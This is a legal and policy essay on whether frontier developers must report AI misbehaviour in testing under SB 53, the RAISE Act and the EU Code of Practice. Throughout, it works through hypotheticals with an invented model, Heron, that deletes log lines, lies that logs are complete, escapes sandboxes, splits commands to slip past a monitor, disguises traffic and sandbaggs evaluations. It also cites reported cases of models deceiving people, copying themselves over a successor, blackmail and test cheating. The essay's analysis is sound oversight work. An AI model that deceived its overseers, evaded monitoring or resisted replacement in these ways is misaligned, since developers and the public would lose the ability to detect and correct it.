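# Whether AI misbehaviour during testing must be reported under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

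## The three instruments and the tests in question

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them heavily, and in some tests a model deceives the people running it or escapes their controls. Whether the company must report this to a public authority depends mainly on three instruments from 2025: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. None makes misbehaviour in a test reportable merely because it happened. SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it, and the Code ties reporting to serious harm. Much of what happens in testing falls between provoked deception and serious harm.

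### What an incident report is for

An incident report is a notice from a developer to a public authority that a particular event has happened. The California legislature explained why it wanted such notices in the findings at the head of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It found that authorities need prompt word of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" so that they can monitor, assess and respond when new models turn out to have dangerous capabilities. A separate finding treats incident reporting as a way to follow the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, meaning its effects after release. The first finding supports reporting events inside a test, since a dangerous capability may well show up there first, but the second gives less support because the developer has released nothing at that stage.

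Publishing test results is a separate duty from reporting incidents. Under SB 53, when a developer with large revenues releases a model, it must publish a summary of how it assessed the gravest risks and what it found, although it may redact trade secrets and security details. An incident report is due within days of the event, whether or not the company plans to release the model, and it goes to officials in confidence. California's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's own use of the model. The public gets only an annual summary of incident reports with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York. A company that describes an episode of deception in its release documents may have met its publication duty, but nothing in SB 53 lets that description replace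 an incident report.

### The two state laws

SB 53 is a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It binds every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

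Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. Developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

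New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the Governor signed it that December, and an amendment she had negotiated became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and defines the reportable event in the same words. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of October 2026 no developer has to report to New York under the Act.

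The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, SB 53 has neither limit and may therefore reach developers outside California. New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so New York's reporting duty could expand without a new statute. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both states let a developer comply through a federal reporting rule instead, if the state office has designated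 one that is at least substantially equivalent. The developer would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours. Under the codified section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), this period starts either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

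Suppose an engineer finds logs on Monday, March 1, 2027 showing that a model disabled its monitoring, and the company's safety committee decides on March 10 that the event is reportable. New York's deadline would be March 4 if the logs alone justified a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California's would be March 16 if a developer discovers an incident when it finds the event, or March 25 if it does so only when it recognises the event as reportable. SB 53 does not define "discover". The ambiguity hardly matters for a death, which is difficult to miss, but deception in a test may come to light only when someone reads the logs, and people may then disagree for some time about how to interpret them.

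Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both statutes use the word "discovers", which is arguably narrower than CalMatters' description of the trigger as what a company believes.

### Critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk

The reportable event in both states is a "critical safety incident", and the definition has four categories. Three of them, the harm categories, require actual harm:

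- death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model.

The remaining category, the deception clause, does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not cover such conduct in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" (the evaluation exclusion).

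Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

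The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model made no material contribution. A drop in a company's share value also does not count as property damage. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists most of these exemptions among its amendments, along with a change that merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk.

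The definition of catastrophic risk covers development and use as well as deployment, so an unreleased model can pose such a risk. The duty to report also applies regardless of release, because it covers any critical safety incident involving any of the developer's frontier models.

### The European code and the statute behind it

The Code of Practice is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page gives its publication date as July 10, 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. The Safety and Security chapter covers incident reporting and applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more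 than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue threshold, but the Code allows lighter reporting by small firms.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU Code of Practice, and xAI has signed only its safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act still requires every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which concerns high-risk AI systems and has its own draft guidance.

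Signing the Code mainly changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act. In its invitation to providers, the European Commission committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code itself carries no fines, but under Article 101 of the Act the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

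The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. In Commitment 9, signatories agree to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, within two to 15 days depending on the harm. A serious incident is one with grave results, such as a death or serious harm to property. It is less clear how a provider should decide whether an incident qualifies. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

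### Five settings in which a model can misbehave

"Testing" covers several activities. The Code's list of evaluation methods includes question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. For reporting purposes, separating five settings is enough, although two of them are not tests in the ordinary sense. The example for all five is an invented model, Heron, whose developer is covered by all three instruments. Heron runs commands on a computer while a monitoring program logs each one. In every setting, Heron deletes some lines from the log and then tells the staff that the log is complete.

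A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Engineers place Heron in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and ask it to break into a practice server. Heron finds the answer key, copies it and deletes the lines that would reveal the copying. The engineers wanted to measure hacking skill and had no plan to test whether Heron would deceive them. Samwald and colleagues use "elicitation" to mean drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing time. The engineers were eliciting hacking skill in this sense, but the evaluation exclusion covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

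Other tests look at what a model tends to do, which the Code calls its propensities. To find out whether Heron will deceive, engineers give it a task, plant a message warning that the monitor will soon block its work, and leave the log open to editing. If Heron deletes lines from the log, this is elicited behaviour, because the test was designed to bring it out. The evaluation exclusion fits this case most easily. The version of Heron tested may also differ from the one customers get, because the Code expects evaluators to have access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures.

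In red-teaming, people act as attackers. A tester spends a day trying to get Heron to do anything harmful, and one of her prompts leads it to falsify the log. One could argue either way about whether her exercise was designed to elicit deception, because she was looking for failures of any kind. The Code requires open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours", so signatories will run many exercises with equally broad aims.

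During a training run, Heron attempts thousands of tasks, an automatic grader rewards success, and Heron learns to delete the record of failed commands because doing so raises its score. The developer is using the grader to change Heron rather than to test it. The state laws also define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If Heron starts deleting these records early in its first training run, its developer could argue that Heron is not yet a frontier model, even though the developer is already a frontier developer.

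Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, whether or not it has released the model. Here the company's staff use Heron to maintain their actual code, so any change Heron has hidden from the log affects a real system. The evaluation exclusion does not apply because no one is running an evaluation. Both state laws require the reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use, so the legislators expected some reports about it.

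Even where the exclusion does not apply, Heron's deletions are reportable in California or New York only if they demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and a few missing lines from a routine coding job might not meet that test. Under the Code, the setting matters much less, but the deletions would be reportable only if they led, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident.

| Instrument | Is harm needed? | Is deception covered? | Are tests excluded? |
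|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes for the harm categories, no for the deception clause | Yes, if it targets the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Only under the deception clause, and only evaluations designed to elicit the deception |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
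| Code of Practice (EU) | Yes, a serious incident | Only if it leads to a serious incident | No |

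## Loss of control counts as an incident in California only after death or injury

The three harm categories in SB 53 do not mention evaluations, so an injury that a model causes during a test is as reportable as one it causes after release. But the categories require harm, which excludes most test events.

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, breaks out of its sandbox and shuts down a hospital's drug dispenser, and a patient falls seriously ill from missing medication. The developer must report this, even if it designed the test to see whether Heron would escape. Now suppose Heron gets into the same hospital's network and copies some files but leaves the dispenser working. None of the harm categories applies, and none would apply if a customer's copy of Heron did the same a year after release. The deception clause might still cover the escape, but only if Heron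 also deceived its developer.

### The three harm categories

In the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, the category for model weights includes their "exfiltration", which means copying them out of the developer's systems. The wording doesn't limit the category to human thieves, so it would arguably also cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server. But even if a foreign intelligence service stole the complete weights of a frontier model, this category would not require a report until the theft led to death or injury. The developer might never learn of that harm, because the thief has no reason to disclose how the stolen copy was used.

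The next category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and it is unclear how much harm it requires. Suppose a terrorist group makes a nerve agent with Heron's expert help and injures 12 people. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialised, because the attack fell far short of the threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. On a looser reading, it has materialised, because the same release could foreseeably have killed hundreds and the category refers to "harm" without giving a number. The strict reading fits the word "materialization" better. It would also mean that the developer need not report the attack, since nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

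Loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage does not count under this category. If Heron escapes and destroys $300 million worth of customers' data without physically hurting anyone, the developer has nothing to report under the harm categories. If the damage were $1.2 billion, the developer would probably have to report it under the category for catastrophic risk, whose definition includes a model evading its developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53* lists loss of control that leads to "major property damage" among the reportable incidents, which is correct only above the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

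The harm condition also weakens the 24-hour duty to warn of imminent danger, because that duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and an event does not qualify under the harm categories until someone has been harmed. If a group steals Heron's weights and announces that it will use them to attack a water supply, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anyone, although most developers presumably would. In its September 11 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of what a developer would have to tell law enforcement. Under the version of the bill the committee was analysing, this discovery would not qualify unless the weapon had already harmed someone.

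### What "loss of control" could mean

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Its nearest phrases are a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", in the definition of catastrophic risk, and a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", in the rules on developers' safety frameworks. Both describe something a model does, whereas "loss of control" describes the position of the people in charge, so it could also cover a software fault that disables the stop button.

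California courts may consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous. The committee analysis of SB 53 described loss of control scenarios as ones in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". This description is broad enough that it might cover any injury an unattended AI agent causes, and customers often use agents so that nobody has to watch them.

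The committee's examples are also revealing. They include:

- a system that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats;
- GPT-4 claiming to be a person with impaired vision, so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots;
- a model that, when its developers were due to replace it, inserted its own code on the computer meant for its successor;
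- a Claude 4 model that, in a staged experiment, indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer.

All of these happened in training or testing and none of them injured anyone, so the enacted category would have covered none of them.

It is uncertain whether people must lose control permanently for an incident to occur, but such a requirement would be hard to defend. Suppose that Heron is running a robotic arm in a laboratory and ignores a stop command. The arm breaks a technician's wrist before a colleague cuts the power four minutes later. If the loss had to be permanent, this would not be an incident, because the staff regained control. But a driver who skids on ice and hits a pedestrian has lost control of the car, even if she regains it a second later, and SB 53 ties the loss to the injury rather than to what happens afterwards. Requiring permanent loss would also fit badly with the 15-day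 deadline, since a developer could rarely know so soon that it would never regain control of a model.

It is less clear whether losing control of one running copy of a model is enough. Suppose a developer runs thousands of copies of Heron, and one that manages prescriptions for a pharmacy ignores an instruction to stop and sends out wrong doses, putting a patient in hospital. Every other copy works normally. The developer could argue that it lost control of one copy and not of Heron, because the Act defines a "frontier model" by the computing power used to train it, which is a fact about the model as a whole. But the deception clause uses the same term for a model that deceives its developer, and a model can only deceive through a running copy. It would be odd if one copy were enough for that clause but not for this one. The narrower reading would also leave the loss-of-control category almost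 empty, because a developer that can still switch off its servers has rarely lost control of every copy.

Under the single-copy reading, not every harmful mistake is a loss of control. If Heron recommends the wrong dose and a nurse gives it, the patient may fall ill, but Heron still did what its users asked and would have stopped if told to. The pharmacy case differs because someone tried to stop the model and could not. Many real cases will lie between the two, such as when an agent injures someone before anyone thinks to intervene.

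The category is even harder to apply to models with published weights. A developer that lets anyone download a model has given up control of the copies rather than lost it. If a user then loses control of a copy and someone gets hurt, the category might still apply, because it does not specify whose control matters and the duty to report covers any incident "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models. The developer would have to report the incident only after discovering it.

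An escape that engineers contain quickly can count, for the same reason as the four minutes with the robotic arm. If Heron leaves its sandbox for 20 minutes and overloads an ambulance dispatch system, and a patient dies waiting, the better reading is that the developer must report a loss of control causing death. If nobody is hurt, there is no loss-of-control incident, even if the escape lasts 20 days. A court would therefore need to decide what "loss of control" means only when someone has died or been injured, which doesn't happen in a typical escape from a test.

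### How the bill narrowed between July and September 2025

The bill covered more in July than in the September 5 text that became law. The earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, prepared for its July 16 hearing, sets out the July 8 text and the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to make.

| Event | Text of July 8 | With the July 16 amendments | Enacted text |
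|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification or exfiltration of weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Materialised catastrophic risk | Reportable if harm results | Reportable if harm results | Reportable if harm results |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | If it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
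| Model first reaches a danger threshold that its developer has set | Not covered | Reportable without any harm | Not covered |

The July amendments made the bill stricter, unlike those of September, which loosened it. The threshold category in the table's last row would have made a test result reportable on its own. If a developer's framework set a threshold for hacking skill and Heron first reached it in a capability evaluation, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General, who was then to receive the reports. The amendments also lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

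By September the bill had dropped the threshold category and added the harm conditions. The committee's September analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including "reducing the scope of certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. It does not name anyone who asked for this change or give a more specific reason.

In July a coalition of trade groups opposing the bill, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, called its approach to critical safety incidents "fundamentally incompatible" with how the industry works, because a developer would have to report incidents in systems that other companies had built on its model and that it did not control. The coalition asked the bill's author to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation, according to the committee's July analysis. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry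 association, objected that the definition of catastrophic risk included risks as abstract as evading human control. It feared that companies would be investigated over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". Of the published objections, this comes closest to an argument for requiring harm, although it was not about the list of incidents.

The software trade group BSA criticised the bill's "vague and unworkable safety incident reporting obligations" in a letter written while the bill still contained the third-party audits added in July. In a letter to Governor Newsom, the Consumer Technology Association complained about the audits and a vague definition of catastrophic risk (CTA, 2025).

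Some changes match a request on record. The California Chamber's coalition had objected that catastrophic risk covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the September text kept only the single incident. No recorded request matches the requirement of death or injury, and the published analyses do not identify who proposed it. The opponents wanted a narrower and clearer duty to report, and got a narrower one. When the California Chamber and two other groups wrote again after the September amendments, the committee's extract from their letter no longer included a complaint about vague triggers, but they still objected to the 15-day deadline.

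Overbreadth explains the change to the weights category better than vagueness does. Under the July text, an employee who opened a model's weights without the right clearance would have caused a reportable incident, even if he closed the file again and told his manager. Vagueness is a poor explanation because it is much easier to establish that someone copied a file without permission than that the copying later led to a death.

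### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

A harm threshold has advantages. Developers can usually tell whether someone has died, so they are less likely to face a penalty of up to $1 million for misjudging how dangerous an unusual test result was. Cal OES, which mainly handles emergencies, would receive few reports and could take each one seriously. The government would also hold a smaller amount of sensitive information. The California Chamber's coalition raised this concern about a separate duty to send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. A report explaining how a model got out of a sandbox could be at least as useful to an attacker.

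A government would probably hear about mass deaths anyway, from hospitals, the police and the press, so a developer's report adds less after a catastrophe than after a single injury. Officials who learn of one death at a hospital may not know that an AI model was involved unless the developer tells them. Even then, the report arrives too late to prevent the first injury. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argued that governments need alerts about incidents "to intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". The committee gave the same purpose in July and again in September, after the amendments had removed the events most likely to give an early warning.

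SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations of a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill in 2024. The group had broader reporting in mind. In a passage that the committee quoted in July, it pointed to reporting systems in other fields that collect "near misses" as well as equipment malfunctions and medical complications. An AI model's escape from a sandbox during testing is a clear example of a near miss if it hurts nobody.

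A reporting rule can be clear without depending on harm. It could require a report whenever a model under test reaches a computer outside the developer's network without permission. Engineers can check that from connection records, often more easily than they can establish that a loss of control caused an injury. Such a rule would produce more reports, but how many more is unknown because developers have had no reason to count these events for the state. Under the harm categories alone, a developer could contain ten harmless escapes from tests without having to report any of them, and California would learn of an escape only after it had injured someone.

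## What counts as a model deceiving its developer

Most misbehaviour in testing harms nobody, so developers must report it in California only if it fits the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that Illinois's reporting law, SB 315, uses the same definition, so the wording matters in Illinois as well as in California and New York.

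The clause has five elements:

1. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques".
2. It uses them "against the frontier developer".
3. It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
4. This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" (the evaluation exclusion).
5. It happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer has to report only if all five elements hold. Even if each independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on so many contested conditions. The evaluation exclusion raises its own problems, so the discussion of the other four elements covers only tests that nobody designed to bring out deception.

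The model that deceives the developer must also be a frontier model. If a developer uses a small model to monitor Heron and the small model falsifies its own records, the developer has no duty to report this, although the text in AGORA encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

### Whether deception requires intent

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", whereas the EU Code of Practice has a definition of deception. There are at least three ways to read the phrase:

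- False belief: the model's conduct leaves the developer believing something untrue.
- Concealment: the model also hides or disguises something.
- Intent: the model hides or disguises it in order to mislead.

Heron's falsified log is the easiest case. Heron deletes the line that records a forbidden command and tells the staff that the log is complete. This is deception on all three readings, except that the intent reading would not cover it if Heron deleted the line for an innocent reason, such as clearing space on a full disk.

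Suppose Heron has to repair a program until it passes 40 tests. It rewrites the tests so that they always pass, and says so in its summary. Heron has cheated, but it has not misled anyone. If it had written only "all 40 tests pass", its summary would have been true but misleading, and much closer to the falsified log. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis mentions a study in which models that were losing at chess sometimes hacked the opposing program to make it forfeit. That is also cheating, and it becomes deception only if the model disguises the hack.

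Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose Heron summarises its day's work and leaves out that it opened a restricted folder with a password it had found. Any summary omits many facts, and Heron may have left this one out for brevity.

| What Heron does | False belief | Concealment | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a log line and calls the log complete | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it did so to hide the command |
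| Rewrites the tests and admits it | No | No | No |
| Leaves the restricted folder out of its summary | Yes, if the staff believe the summary is complete | Probably, if the staff had asked which folders it opened | Only if it left the folder out to mislead them |

The false-belief reading is too broad. Under it, a model that miscounted the lines in a log and reported the wrong number would be deceiving its developer. The words "uses" and "to subvert" also suggest conduct with an aim, which favours requiring some form of intent. But Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is "notoriously hard to define", especially if it depends on the intentions of AI agents.

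But showing intent need not mean proving that a model has a mind like a person's, because engineers can rerun the model and see what its behaviour depends on. Suppose they run Heron 100 times on a task where the log records forbidden commands, and 100 times where it records only permitted ones. If Heron deletes log lines in 60 of the first 100 runs and 1 of the second 100, the deletions clearly depend on what the lines would reveal. A habit of clearing disk space would not produce that pattern. The most workable reading seems to be that a model deceives its developer when it hides something and its behaviour shows that it does so because of what the developer would otherwise see.

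Another possible defence is that the model was simply using every available means to solve its task. Arnold and Llerena note that this is how one could see a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This may explain why a model acted, but it doesn't rule out deception. A burglar who disguises himself as a repairman deceives the owner even if he only wants the jewellery. The working group behind SB 53 also described deception as a means, warning in a passage the committee quoted that capable systems may develop deceptive behaviours "to achieve their objectives", including by circumventing oversight.

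### Whom the model must deceive

The clause does not mention users, although the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user". This difference was already in the July 8 text and remained after a heavy redraft, so a court would probably treat it as deliberate. If Heron falsely tells a pharmacist that it has checked a dose, it has deceived a user and the clause does not apply. The clause might apply if the developer monitors its customers' logs for dangerous behaviour and Heron also writes the false claim in those logs.

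It is less clear whether deceiving an outside evaluator counts as deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena describe an example from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in which a model asked to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If a developer hires an evaluator and relies on its results, a model that deceives the evaluator arguably also deceives the developer, much as an employee who lies to a company's auditor deceives the company. SB 53 gives this view some support. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, which suggests that the legislature saw such testing as part of development. The argument is much weaker when an evaluator tests a released model on their own initiative, because that work is not part of the developer's monitoring.

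Deceiving another company does not count by itself. If Heron uses a stolen password to pose as a bank employee, Heron's developer would have to report this under the clause only if Heron also hid the break-in from the developer. The same applies if the other company is a frontier developer that uses Heron under licence, because the clause protects the controls of the model's own developer.

Deceiving an automated monitor should count as deceiving the developer that relies on it. Suppose Heron splits a forbidden command into harmless-looking pieces so that a monitor lets it through. One could argue that Heron deceived nobody, because no employee looked at the command and so no person believes anything false about it. This would be a poor reading, because the clause expressly covers monitoring and a developer that runs thousands of copies of a model cannot have people read every command.

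### Subverting a control or using a gap

To subvert a control, a model has to defeat something that the developer put in place. Suppose Heron is solving hacking puzzles in a sandbox and finds the answers on an outside server. Whether it subverted a control depends on how it got there:

- The engineers forgot to block the server, and Heron connected to it. Heron used a gap that nobody guarded, so it did not subvert a control.
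- The engineers blocked all outside traffic except software updates, and Heron disguised its request as an update. Heron subverted a control by deception.
- The engineers told Heron not to use the internet but did not block it, and Heron connected anyway. SB 53 does not define "controls", so it is unclear whether an instruction is one. If it is, Heron subverted it, but openly and without deception.

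The answer changes in the first and last cases if Heron then deletes the connection from its records. Whatever one thinks of the gap or the instruction, Heron has now used deception to subvert the developer's monitoring. Deleting the entry defeats the purpose of a log, which is to let people find out later what happened. That is true even if, as a developer might argue, Heron already had the answers by then and the deletion did not help it get past anything.

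It is also unclear whether scoring a model's work counts as monitoring it. On a broad view it does, because a score tells the developer what the model did. The fake web app would then satisfy this element. On a narrower view, the clause covers only measures that restrict a model or detect danger. This fits better with the rest of SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk, but some false scores would satisfy the element even on this view. Large developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the precautions they take as a result. Suppose Heron can solve 50 hacking tasks but deliberately fails 30 of them, which researchers call "sandbagging", and so stays below the threshold at which its developer would tighten security. That false score defeats a safety control, whereas the fake web app only gets a model credit for work it did not do.

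The deception does not have to succeed. The words "to subvert" describe what the model was trying to do, so a developer that discovers within a minute that Heron has been editing the log should still consider whether the other elements hold. If only lasting success counted, the clause would almost never apply, because a developer can report only deception it has discovered.

### Materially increased catastrophic risk

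The risk element was a late addition, made in the September 5 text of the bill, which added the words about catastrophic risk. The July 8 text ended the clause with the evaluation exclusion, and the amendments for the July 16 hearing left it that way. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways the bill had narrowed, but this change is at best covered by a general entry about "narrowing and refining various definitions". An online summary of the signed law, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, marks the new conditions of death or injury as recent amendments but quotes the risk element without comment.

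The addition greatly narrowed the clause. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report Heron for hiding one forbidden command during a routine coding job. The developer can now argue that the enacted text doesn't require a report, because the episode has nothing to do with mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

The enacted clause uses the verb "demonstrates", but the same online summary describes it as covering deceptive behaviour "that increases catastrophic risks", which is a different condition. Suppose Heron, running in a sandbox that the engineers erase an hour later, hides an attempt to copy its own weights. The attempt does not increase the risk, because Heron is the same model before and after it. But it may show that Heron is more dangerous than anyone had thought, which should be enough under the enacted wording.

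Deception alone can't be enough, however. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will cause mass harm while evading its developer's control, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls has already gone some way towards evading control. If this always satisfied the risk element, the September words would add nothing. A developer therefore needs evidence that connects the deception to harm on a very large scale. Several kinds of evidence could help:

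- What the model hid. An attempt to break into a power company's network matters more than a skipped software test.
- What the model can do. Deception by a model that can carry out major cyberattacks is more dangerous than the same deception by a weak one.
- How often it happens. A model that falsifies its log in 30 of 100 reruns is a different problem from one that does so once in 10,000.
- How realistic the conditions were. Arnold and Llerena collect questions from the researcher Stephen Casper about how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts and incentives pushed the model towards the behaviour, and how far its safeguards differed from those of released models.

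"Increased" also requires a baseline, which SB 53 does not give. Suppose Heron's developer had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and its safety team raises this to 1 in 10,000 after the incident. The estimate has risen tenfold, but by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The developer could call the increase material or immaterial depending on which figure it uses. It could also argue that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too small to be "material" and so does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

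A sensible baseline is the risk if the developer's controls had worked as intended. SB 53 does not require this baseline, but the clause is about subverting those controls, and the comparison shows how much more dangerous the model is when it can get around them. The developer's previous estimate would be a worse baseline. A developer that had already rated Heron as very dangerous might not have to report the incident, because it would barely raise that estimate, while one that had assumed Heron was safe would have to. The previous model would also be a worse baseline, because if it falsified logs just as often, Heron's deception would show no increase in risk. Deception would then become less reportable as it became more common.

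Arnold and Llerena consider the risk element the hardest to satisfy in the Hugging Face case. They argue that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, so greater hacking skill doesn't distinguish this incident. They also point to the limited financial damage and the lack of injuries. The first argument is a good reason to ask for more than evidence of skill. The second deserves less weight, because the clause does not require harm and a harmless event can still be good evidence of a serious risk.

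### Who decides

The developer decides first whether an event counts, since nobody else is likely to know about it. Cal OES reviews the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not let it issue rules on what the clause means. It can make rules only to designate federal standards that developers may follow instead. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them.

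If a large developer does not report and the Attorney General sues, a court would decide whether the elements were met. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours reporting in doubtful cases. The law excuses false statements about risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to report, so a developer that honestly misjudged the risk could still face a penalty.

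The Attorney General would first have to hear about the event. An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she has reasonable cause for her belief. A safety engineer who thought Heron's deception was reportable could therefore go to the Attorney General even if her managers disagreed. An outside contractor who found the same evidence would not be protected from retaliation, because the September amendments removed contractors from the bill's protection.

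### The circularity objection

Under the clause, a developer has to report an incident only after it has established that the model is both deceptive and dangerous, which often requires a longer investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is the wrong order, because a government wants incident reports so that it can find out whether a model is deceptive or dangerous.

Suppose an engineer finds six lines missing from Heron's log. Either Heron deleted them or a faulty script did. To find out, her team has to compare the log with network records, read Heron's written reasoning and rerun the task many times, which takes five weeks. Until then, the developer can say it has discovered only missing lines, not a critical safety incident. If the investigation is inconclusive, the developer may never report the missing lines to California.

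The best reply is that the developer has the logs, the model and the staff to rerun the test, so it can often establish facts that officials have no way of learning. A duty to report those facts is useful even if the developer has to classify the event first. Doctors also have to recognise measles before they can report it, and that does not make their reporting duty circular. SB 53 requires only a short description and lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, so the legislature evidently did not expect the first report to be complete.

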